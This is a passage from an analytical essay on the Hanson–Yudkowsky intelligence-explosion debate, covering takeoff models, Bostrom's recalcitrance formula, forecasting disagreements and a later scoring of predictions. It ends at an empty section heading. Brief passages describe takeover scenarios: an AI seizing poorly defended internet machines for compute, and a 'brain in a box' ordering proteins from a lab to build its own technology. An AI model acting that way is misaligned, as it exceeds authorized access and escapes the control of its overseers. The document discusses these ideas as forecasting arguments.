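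Human culture works much faster, but he thought it had the same limitation. Writing and science changed how people use their brains without changing the brains, which have the same parts as those of the first farmers. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs from evidence, could not rewrite his own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky called the unchanging part of such a process its "protected" level. In his view, human brains had stayed roughly constant throughout history while the things they produced kept improving.

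A program that fully understood its own code could change every part of itself that did the thinking, and the improved version would then do the next round of work. Yudkowsky therefore refused to extend Hanson's growth curves past the arrival of such a program, because all the data behind them came from a world in which brains stayed the same. He was willing to extend them for a smaller change. If the next great invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so.

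Hanson replied that being able to change oneself does not bring the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of weak systems, and compared a weak AI to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He needed to show that a stronger system would find one good change after another.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky gave several separate reasons why progress might suddenly speed up, and only the last of them requires a machine that rewrites itself.

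In a *cascade*, one development makes the next one easier. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from November 2008, gives the example of farming, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and so to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, where some people could spend their lives on one subject. A cascade can look like a sudden jump even if the people or genes behind it are no better at searching for improvements than before, because they have come across a run of easy ones.

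An *insight* is knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Yudkowsky used chess as an example in *Hard Takeoff* the following month. Human players seem to rise in rank roughly in proportion to how long they study, while a program that searches through possible moves usually needs exponentially more computing for the same gains. He thought the players had learned regularities of the game that let them ignore most moves. Insights can lead to other insights, but repeating Newton's work would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

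A *cycle* uses the output of one round as the input to the next. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as his model. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite in alternating layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits each split causes. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

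On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team began pulling out a control rod that absorbed neutrons. Each time they pulled it a little further, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered it out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept climbing. The value of *k* was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run, a rise of about 16,000 times.

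Yudkowsky contrasted this with a *k* of 0.9994. At that value, one split leads on average to 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700, splits before the chain dies out. At 1.0006 the chain has no such limit. Someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong, even though each neutron behaved as before.

For an AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. Nobody can calculate AI's *k* in advance as Fermi did for the pile, and it may fall as the easy improvements run out. A *k* just above 1 is enough to sustain a chain reaction, but the reaction may be slow. At 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 rounds. That took two minutes in Fermi's pile, because each round lasted about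 a tenth of a second. If each round of AI research took a month, doubling at the same *k* would take almost a century.

*Recursion* occurs when the improver improves itself. Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic* gives two examples, both of them failures. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the code faster. Suppose that one makes itself 20% faster when run on its own code, and that the extra speed gives it time to find a few more savings. On his assumptions, the second round brings the total gain to 24%, the third brings it to 24.8%, and further rounds never take it beyond 25%. Each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before, so *k* is 0.2.

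Lenat's self-modifying program Eurisko came closer. For instance, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It became champion at Traveller, a war game in which players design space fleets, without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to enough new ones, even though Lenat was stepping in to prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko could rewrite itself but had no insight to guide the rewriting. He expected the real foom when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

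More computing power could also speed up a system that improves itself slowly. In *Hard Takeoff* he imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned changes, but then rents a great deal of computing power or takes over poorly defended machines on the internet. If 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the changes take five years instead. Any improvement to its code also takes effect on all the new hardware, so *k* may rise above 1.

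Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the mathematics of a system that feeds its output back into its own growth. If the owner spends the interest each year, total returns grow linearly, *y* = *m*·*t*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth is proportional to the amount already there, d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*, and returns grow exponentially, *y* = e^(*m*·*t*). Evolution with a fixed procedure had produced steady or slightly accelerating improvement in brains, and people with fixed brains had produced exponential or faster growth in technology. He argued that when technology, the last product in this chain, takes over the optimising at its start, progress should either fizzle out or explode, because a gentle takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

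This is one of the weaker steps. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* objected that *m* in the bond equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he had said himself that no mathematics would predict its course. He answered that one can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing its exact path. That is true, but his critics were disputing how small the equivalent gap is for AI. Hanson objected that in real growth dozens of factors usually reinforce one another, yet total growth is still exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A foom would require the feedback between an AI and its own design to be much stronger than everything slowing it down.

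### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's best evidence that the loop might be strong came from human origins. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by the figure he used, and their lines separated around five million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Yet only humans build technological civilisations, and that difference did not require a hundred times the computing power or a thousand times as many genes.

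Progress toward human intelligence did not visibly slow down along the way. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky inferred that evolution, a blind search under roughly constant selection pressure, had not met diminishing returns up to the human level. He saw no reason for them to begin exactly there, because human thinking has many obvious flaws, and he thought an intelligent designer should do at least as well as a blind search.

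He called this only a light suggestion of a threshold in general intelligence, where a machine becomes far more powerful once the last necessary part is in place. The human advantage might also have come from a cascade of many changes, and a machine built by programmers might develop quite differently. In 2013, announcing a longer report, Yudkowsky proposed a more careful reading of the brain sizes. He took them as evidence that extra brain had become more worth having over time, presumably because its wiring had improved, and not as a direct measure of how much intelligence a bigger brain adds. This reading complicates the evidence, which still favours the idea that better design can matter more than size.

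The argument next requires many great improvements rather than one, and Hanson's main objection was that powerful general insights are rare. At their live debate in 2011 he agreed that something had happened to humans. The obvious candidate was language, which let people pass on what they learned and build on it. But Hanson questioned how many more things like that there were. An AI in a basement would start far behind a civilisation that had accumulated knowledge for a very long time, and he still thought one or two discoveries would not close the gap. He suggested that a small group of people with better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to everyone else.

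Yudkowsky thought it would take about ten more deep insights to understand intelligence well enough to build it, and certainly not a thousand. To outcompete the world, he said, "you just need one or two" on the scale of the human advance. His case also relied on speed. Natural selection took millions of years to produce what a person can now work out in hours, and he saw no reason the time could not shrink again.

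The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that there was at least one such step and that an unintelligent process could produce it, but it can't settle how many remain. Hanson had already made a related point in 2008, when Yudkowsky argued that correcting the flaws in human thinking would raise a mind well above the human level. Hanson said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

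It is also unclear why the human step looked so sudden. In a later Alignment Forum discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, participants considered whether other species lack even the beginnings of culture because evolution overlooked an easy change, or because culture is of little use to an animal that is not nearly human in other ways. One participant expected AI to improve continuously either way, because developers keep judging their systems by usefulness. Evolution never selected apes for their usefulness at science. If that explains the jump, developers need not see a similar one in AI.

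### A brain in a box in a basement

In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky combined these ideas in a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had borrowed. A small team, much like the AI projects of the time, combines its own deep new insights with published research and works in a basement to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI learns what people already know by reading much of the internet. It then works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and uses the proteins to start building its own technology.

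Speed makes this more plausible. A computer performs billions of steps a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second. If the right software could do the same thinking as a person a million times faster, a year of thought would take about 31 seconds, and 2,400 years of thought, roughly the time since Socrates, would take less than a day.

Hanson still considered this unlikely, though he was glad that somebody was working on it. He argued that a program that knows almost nothing would have to outgrow the whole world while everyone else kept improving their own machines. In December 2008 he had estimated that its total ability to get things done would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected this picture. He imagined people pushing the AI up to a critical point over some number of years, then a rise of two to six orders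 of magnitude before it has nanotechnology, and more after that. He thought people could gain at least three orders of magnitude in scientific thinking just by not going to the bathroom, clinging to silly ideas or chasing red herrings.

Yudkowsky expected the growth to stay in one place because he thought nobody could rewrite human brains until an AI was already superintelligent. Human brains would therefore not benefit from the first rounds of self-improvement. This explains why people would be left behind, but not why other AI projects would be. When Hanson pressed him about those other projects, Yudkowsky distinguished between whether such a program can exist and who would get it first and by how much. He had argued the first question far more extensively.

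### Returns on reinvested thinking

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that economists mostly treat discovery as happening outside their models, in the heads of engineers and scientists. Readers told him about endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics in which new ideas come from investment in research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he restated his case in terms an economist would recognise.

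He now identified the central issue as the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. Investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms yields mental work, which goes into making larger, faster or better-designed minds that do more mental work. Good's intelligence explosion requires each round to return enough to make the next one bigger. The reactor's *k* was a rough version of the same quantity, but returns can change as the system improves.

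Yudkowsky also proposed a way to make the dispute depend less on intuition. Both sides should write down return-on-investment curves, showing how much ability a given amount of thinking adds at each level, and then say which curves history had already ruled out. The announcement on MIRI's website, *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013), lists human evolution, Moore's Law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs among the relevant evidence. On one possible curve, for example, each step up in intelligence takes ten times as much effort as the step before. Yudkowsky could say that the history of human brains counts against this curve, while Hanson could ask why a curve for natural selection should apply to programmers.

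Yudkowsky thought ordinary trend forecasts ignored how more powerful computers could change the rate of progress. He illustrated this in the report with an anecdote, which the critical blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had drawn a graph on which a $1,000 computer becomes as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the same Moore's Law trend. When Yudkowsky first met Kurzweil, he asked why the trend stayed the same throughout. He reasoned that if thinking produces better chips, a billionfold increase in the supply of thinking should make some difference to how fast chips improve.

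The report posed these as open problems, which Yudkowsky hoped economists would take up. It brought him somewhat closer to Hanson's methods, but not to his conclusions. Later models quantified the returns with a parameter called *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its simplest form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, state it as

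rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the effort going into improving the system, a narrower sense than Yudkowsky's. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If *I* is intelligence, *O* is effort and *R* is recalcitrance, the rate of improvement is d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Whether improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how *O* and *R* change as *I* grows.

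Suppose first that people do all the work, at a constant rate, and that recalcitrance stays the same. Then *O*/*R* is a constant, *a*, and intelligence grows in a straight line:

*I* = 1 + *a*·*t*

The starting level is set at 1. Now suppose that the system does the work itself, so that effort is proportional to its ability, while recalcitrance still doesn't change. Then d*I*/d*t* = *a*·*I*, which is the reinvested bond again:

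*I* = e^(*a*·*t*)

Finally, suppose that recalcitrance also falls as the system improves, halving each time its intelligence doubles. Then d*I*/d*t* = *a*·*I*², and

*I* = 1 / (1 − *a*·*t*)

With *a* at 0.1 a year, all three begin at the same speed, but they soon separate:

| Years | Outside effort only | System's own effort | Own effort, falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
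| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |

In the last column each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at ten years. No real machine can do that, so physical limits or some new difficulty would have to stop the growth first. Still, for the first five years the three columns would be hard to tell apart in practice.

Recalcitrance might equally well rise. If it doubles each time intelligence doubles, a system that does all its own research improves only at a constant rate. If it quadruples, progress keeps slowing down, and *I* is the square root of 1 + 2*a*·*t*, which is 1.7 after ten years. These examples count against Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must fizzle or explode, since growth never stops and never explodes under a wide range of laws of diminishing returns. How fast that growth looks to people depends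 on *a*, and the formula doesn't give its value. The formula doesn't define a unit of intelligence either, and a curve that is exponential on one scale can be a straight line on another.

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Yudkowsky's two-year foom would be moderate on this scale. The reading group understood Bostrom's main argument for speed to be that optimisation power would grow enormously. People would pour effort into a promising project until the system could do most of the work of improving itself.

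His case for low recalcitrance persuaded fewer people. One participant in *Superintelligence 6* thought it depended largely on stores of unused hardware and written knowledge that an AI could suddenly exploit. To the participant, these looked like one-off gains that developers had probably used up already. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats the evidence as mixed. Costs in many industries fall as firms gain production experience, which might suggest that improvement gets easier with effort. But part of the fall comes from progress elsewhere in the economy, which an isolated project would not have made. When people keep optimising a single system, returns often diminish.

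## Two ways to forecast something without precedent

At a conference in Oxford in 2008, Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. Yudkowsky later wrote that this had never occurred to him because he had not thought of his view as something that should produce numbers. The two men disagreed about AI partly because they disagreed about what a forecaster may rely on when nothing quite like the event has happened before. They argued about this in several posts that November and December.

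### Trends and the causes behind them

Yudkowsky explained his position in "The Weak Inside View", a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. An *inside view* is a forecast that works through the causes operating in the case itself. An *outside view* assumes that the new case will turn out about as similar past cases did. Yudkowsky thought both were useful, but in different situations. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch, because they can use physics to predict the behaviour of each part. But where people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common, looking at how similar projects turned out gives better forecasts.

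He thought neither method suited AI that improves itself, because nobody can calculate its behaviour in advance and the causes behind earlier progress would have changed. He proposed a *weak inside view*, in which the forecaster pictures the causes and draws rough conclusions only where the evidence strongly favours one side. The forecaster may say, for example, that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time will halve.

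His main example was Moore's Law. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended the trend to 2015. But he objected, as he did with Kurzweil's graph, to extending it past the point where machines do the engineers' thinking. If minds a million times faster than the engineers took over their work, he expected chips to improve faster, but he would not say how much faster or whether the curve would still be exponential.

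Even without numbers, Yudkowsky's forecast could be proved wrong. In a later post, he listed outcomes that his analysis ruled out, such as an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever human and then stops. But he could not point to past successes of his method. He could not think of a past case in which extending a trend and reasoning weakly from causes had given opposite answers. He also admitted that he had worked out part of his account of when to use each method after reaching his conclusion.

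He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his sequence of growth modes did not continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, and called it "one or two bits of surprise". An event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and an event with a one in four chance carries two. Hanson therefore did not treat the historical pattern as a law, yet he gave less than 1% to a single AI's sudden rise to overwhelming power. If such a rise would break the pattern, it is only one of many ways the pattern could fail, and his estimates imply that it has at most a 4% chance (0.01 divided by 0.25) even if the pattern does break.

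### Which abstractions to trust

Hanson disliked the contrast between surface trends and deep causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he argued that all reasoning ignores some details, and that which ones to ignore depends on the purpose. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs to know its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils. Someone who wants to hang it on a wall needs to know its colour and texture instead. Hanson preferred to think about machine minds using abstractions from the study of innovation and economic growth, because thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases over decades.

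Yudkowsky replied that deciding which things belong together already depends on a view of causes. Hanson had said that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either, but anyone who imagines packing it sees that shape matters too. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from what its poison does where nerves meet muscles. Knowledge of the poison would support the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky thought that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion.

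Hanson's main reason for caution, given in "Test Near, Apply Far", was that it is "way too easy" to invent theories, so people should test them where evidence is plentiful before relying on them where it is scarce. For example, an astronomer who explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should ask where to find or make some nearby. Many stories will fit a few remote events, so a good fit does not show that a story is true. The next day Hanson compared forecasts of an intelligence explosion to dot-com business plans in which sales grow slowly and then shoot up. Even if half of all the models a founder can think of end in billions of profit, investors should ask how often a million-dollar venture has made billions.

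Yudkowsky answered in "Underconstrained Abstractions" that well-tested theories have the same problem. The history of Moore's Law is consistent with chips improving simply as time passes, because companies invest more and more, or through the work of researchers who think at a fixed speed. These explanations lead to very different forecasts once computers do the research.

He found another example in an economic theory in which new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. With *N* ideas there are *N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!) combinations, which is 120 for ten ideas and 161,700 for a hundred. But the theory's results require only that there be more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that feature would fit the growth data equally well, so the fit is not evidence that people come up with ideas this way.

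Yudkowsky then criticised Hanson's own growth model, which adds machine workers to a textbook equation but leaves out machines that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson answered that the simplest models use one quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours and their speed. Yudkowsky objected that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that having a hundred times as many researchers is not equivalent to giving researchers a hundred times as long to work. Hanson allowed that a model could treat speed separately, but he did not say how many changes were too many. This is a weakness in his position, because without such a limit people can apply the rule more strictly to their opponents than to themselves.

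Hanson has still kept to the rule. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that participants trust untested abstractions.

### Farming and human brains, read both ways

The two methods give different answers about what farming implies for AI. Hanson grouped farming with the arrival of humans and of industry because growth jumped each time. In these cases, he thought, the first to make the change kept a large lead only where others could not copy them. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he expected AI to bring a worldwide jump in growth unless the barriers to sharing information were closer to those between humans and chimpanzees than to those between early farmers.

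Yudkowsky thought farming showed only what a new technology does when its inventors' brains stay the same. Human brains are a better comparison, and humans did not share that advantage with any other species. But Yudkowsky did not extrapolate from brains either. He thought only the origin of life was comparable in scale to the start of self-improvement, and he used that comparison to suggest how large the event would be, not how it would unfold.

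Both men were explaining the rise of humans after the fact, and neither method would obviously have predicted it. Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have forecast human intelligence using only ideas that somebody could have tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job, so his rule of relying on tested ideas could miss the most important event of its kind. Yudkowsky also doubted his own foresight. He wondered whether, watching the first self-copying molecule, he would have foreseen birds and people or expected it to reach the walls of the tidal pool and stop.

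The example also makes their disagreement seem narrower than a clash of philosophies. Hanson's condition is about how easily rivals can copy an AI advance, and nobody can judge that without looking at how the systems work. Yudkowsky needed to know how strongly better thinking leads to still better thinking, which is hard to settle without measurements.

A forecast based on history can still be bold, depending on how far back the forecaster looks. The world economy grew by a few per cent a year over the past century, and someone who considers only that period will expect similar growth to continue. Hanson considered two million years and expected an economy that would double in between a week and a month.

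### A tournament meant to produce agreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to forecast how technology might change the world. Its participants included 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster put the chance at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%.

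The organisers wanted the groups to learn from each other. They gave participants incentives to explain their reasoning clearly and to predict what the other group would say, and they circulated the arguments. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the experts' was still 25%, so the ratio between them had grown from five to ten.

The forecasters had so many questions to answer that perhaps none of them had studied the opposing arguments properly. The institute therefore recruited 22 people with differing views on AI for a follow-up. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months on the arguments, and had to summarise the other side's case to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. The institute had chosen people who disagreed, and they may have been harder to persuade than most, but after that much work simple misunderstanding is a poor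 explanation for their disagreement.

Superforecasters have something like the credentials that Hanson asked for, since their methods have worked on many near-term, familiar questions. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a paper on the tournament's forecasts, finds limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates or to events unlike those of the past. The question about 15% growth involves all three. Their record therefore gives only modest support to the 2.5% figure, though that does not make the experts right.

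### Why the arguments failed to persuade

Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are weak compared with people's *priors*, the beliefs they held before hearing them, which come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. The author, a sceptic about explosive growth who took part in the 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*, finds that people are still making the same points about bottlenecks, slow adoption and the limits of intelligence.

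The author admits that the explanation is circular if a weak argument just means one that fails to persuade, and so examines an actual argument, a 2026 model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Growth in the model exceeds 20% and heads toward infinity under some assumptions, but stays ordinary under others. People can learn from such a model what their assumptions imply, but it gives them little reason to change them. Hanson made the same complaint about business plans in 2008.

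Bayes's theorem gives "weak" a precise meaning:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

A 2.5% chance is odds of 1 to 39, and a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. To raise a superforecaster's estimate from 2.5% to 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Evidence only twice as likely would raise the estimate to about 5%.

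This partly supports the Asterisk explanation, but it does not explain why the gap widened. If each group already knew its own side's arguments and learned only the other side's, even weak arguments should have brought the medians slightly closer, provided both groups judged their strength in the same way. Instead, the superforecasters' odds roughly halved, moving further from the other group's. Medians can hide much individual movement, but the groups seem to have differed in how they judged the arguments as well as in their starting estimates.

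Other evidence suggests that they differ about causes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human survival mostly differed about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, argued that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, which is very close to Hanson's view. Across all topics, guests left about a third of their causal assumptions unstated. Podcast guests are not a sample of forecasters, and human survival is a different subject from growth. But Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reaches a similar conclusion about growth. He thinks the main difference is that economists take *weak links* seriously. These are tasks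 that machines cannot yet do, so they limit output however cheap everything else becomes.

Priors may also be less reliable than a lifetime of evidence suggests. In a later survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected growth to stay close to its historical trend. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the researchers suggested that respondents may have kept too close to the past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

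### What should change both groups' minds

Evidence should move both groups if they agree beforehand that it is much more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose they agree that a certain result has a 60% chance of appearing within three years if explosive growth is coming, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing that result multiplies both groups' odds of explosive growth by six. The table shows the combined effect of several independent results of this strength.

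| Results seen | Starting at 2.5% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 13% | 67% |
| 2 | 48% | 92% |
| 3 | 85% | 99% |

The first result widens the gap between the two forecasts in percentage points, even though both forecasters respond correctly. Their forecasts are close only after the third result. If the first result does not appear, they should lower their forecasts to about 1% and 13%. The results also have to be independent. Three similar models released in the same year would provide little more evidence than one.

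The Forecasting Research Institute found that economists, AI experts and superforecasters all expected AI to improve greatly by 2030. The economists still expected economic growth to stay near its trend, so another impressive model should not change their forecasts much.

Some forecasts can be checked quickly but would barely help decide between the two groups. According to *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on AI training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year. The experts, who in this comparison included people from outside AI, expected 5.7% to 19.5%. The research group Epoch used a range of 34% to 91.4%. Growth at Epoch's rates would give both groups reason to revise their picture of AI.

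The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), drafted mainly by language models under human direction, proposes more demanding tests. It says people who expect human-level AI to take a long time should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. These are good tests of when human-level AI will arrive, but someone who thinks weak links limit growth could accept both results and still expect ordinary growth. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Evidence that AI helps to build better AI supports Yudkowsky's view of the direction, but is less useful for judging the speed.

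Only evidence about how much capable machines raise output could change both groups' views on growth. If AI takes over most of the work in a laboratory or an industry, the whole operation might speed up enormously, or the remaining human tasks might hold it back. Forecasters on both sides could write down how large a speed-up they expect after a year or two in many laboratories and industries. Hanson gave companies similar advice about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. He said the markets could forecast distant topics, but that anyone who doubted them should test them on many similar questions that would be answered soon.

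## Whether a few insights or large resources make AI better

AI systems have improved enormously since 2008, so we can now ask what improved them. Yudkowsky expected most progress to come from a few deep insights, and thought a small team might have them. Hanson expected it to come mainly from cheaper hardware, accumulated knowledge and many small improvements, and no small team could supply all of those itself.

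In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book, Yudkowsky estimated about ten insights (p. 445) and said that one or two big ones might be enough (p. 450). He made his boldest claim about hardware in a comment (pp. 256–257). The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed. He guessed, as a "very rough eyeball estimate", that a desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", could run a mind about as formidable as a human one. He reasoned that evolution had designed the brain poorly and built it from very slow neurons. In 2013 he still expected better algorithms to matter most, but he allowed that some large agency might build the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware (p. 628).

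Hanson thought insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones (page 144). In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architectures accounted for little of the recent success (page 497). One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

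How many insights AI needs and how much hardware it needs are separate questions, though both men tended to treat them as one. A few insights could account for most of the improvement in AI and still be useless without an enormous computer.

### The 2023 scoring

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor scored the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. To avoid picking only very good or very bad predictions, the scorer took them all from the debate book, which has some 700 pages. The scorer kept claims on which the 15 years after the debate had brought strong evidence, mostly ones that the two men had made more than once, and worded each so that Yudkowsky would agree and Hanson would disagree. The loser on each claim was the man whose view would have made later events more surprising. The scorer admitted to skimming parts of the book and possibly missing important statements.

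| Claim, as Yudkowsky would put it | Pages | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | 226–228 | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will arrive before ems | 26, 682 | Yudkowsky, but only a small point, since both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily share what they have learned | 278–280, 339–340 | Hanson, clearly |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | 663 | Hanson, clearly |
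| Algorithms matter much more than compute | 257, 497, 601–628 | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture | 448–449 | Too unclear to call; leans to Hanson if language models matter more than game-playing programs |
| A few insights are enough | 144, 351, 445, 450, 496 | Hanson on the number of insights; Yudkowsky if the claim is that simple designs work across many subjects |

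The scorer considered the first five fairly easy to judge. Overall, Hanson did "a little better", although someone who weighed the items differently could call it a tie or a large win for Hanson. Giving Cyc a lot of weight might make it a tie, but the scorer thought compute should count for more. The scorer also endorsed Hanson's rule of relying on tested ideas. Hanson had used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and improvements would spread, while Yudkowsky had based his expectations about compute partly on the evolution of the brain.

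Seven items are a small sample, and the two on sharing are nearly the same item counted twice. The verdict on Cyc also needs qualifying. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's hand-written knowledge, which today's leading systems don't need. In 2011 he conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. But he was much less wrong about AI's need for content than about how AI would get it, because language models do depend on a vast store of knowledge, which they take from text that people had already written.

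Readers objected to several verdicts, especially the one on whether AI systems share knowledge. Laboratories mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Averaging the internal numbers of two neural networks can combine what they have learned, but as a rule only if both started from the same partly trained network, so developers cannot simply transfer knowledge between different companies' language models this way. They can train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses efficiency gains in running models separately from those in training. He thinks distillation explains most of the recent gains in running them, which are roughly threefold a year. Knowledge therefore does spread between AI systems, as Hanson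 expected, but mainly through their outputs.

Other readers defended Yudkowsky on compute. They argued that a laptop could run a small language model by 2023, so most of the computing power was needed to train the model rather than to use it. They also argued that if researchers in 2008 had been given the main AI papers of the 2010s, they might have made a lot of progress with the machines they had. But the laptop models were far below human level and no longer learning, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a mind of human ability on a much weaker machine.

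Some readers thought the scorer had been too kind to Hanson. His respect for Cyc suggested that he expected each skill to need a lot of separate engineering, so a single network that picks up many skills from text should have surprised him too. One reviewer argued that if informed people still disagree about who was right, the original claims may have been too vague to count as forecasts. That criticism seems fair for the last two rows of the table, but not for Cyc or the desktop computer.

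### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

Yudkowsky has cited two later systems as evidence for his side. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had taken centuries to build their knowledge of Go, and that the program did better without it after three days of learning. He thought Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to be a barrier to rapid gains.

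Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well. Its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear winner, so a program can produce any amount of useful experience. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map, first learned from records of human play.

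The other system was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He said he had argued in the debate that people have brain areas for vision but no "Car Design Cortex", yet still design cars. GPT-3 was even simpler in design and worked across even more subjects than he had expected.

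The scorer searched the debate book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find this argument. The book does contain a related prediction by Yudkowsky that an AI with humanlike ability in biological research would need a whole mind behind it, and could therefore learn many other jobs. This prediction is about how broad such a system would be and leaves open how simple its design is. Yudkowsky remembered the debate more favourably than the text supports, but the prediction he did make has turned out well.

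### Compute since 2012

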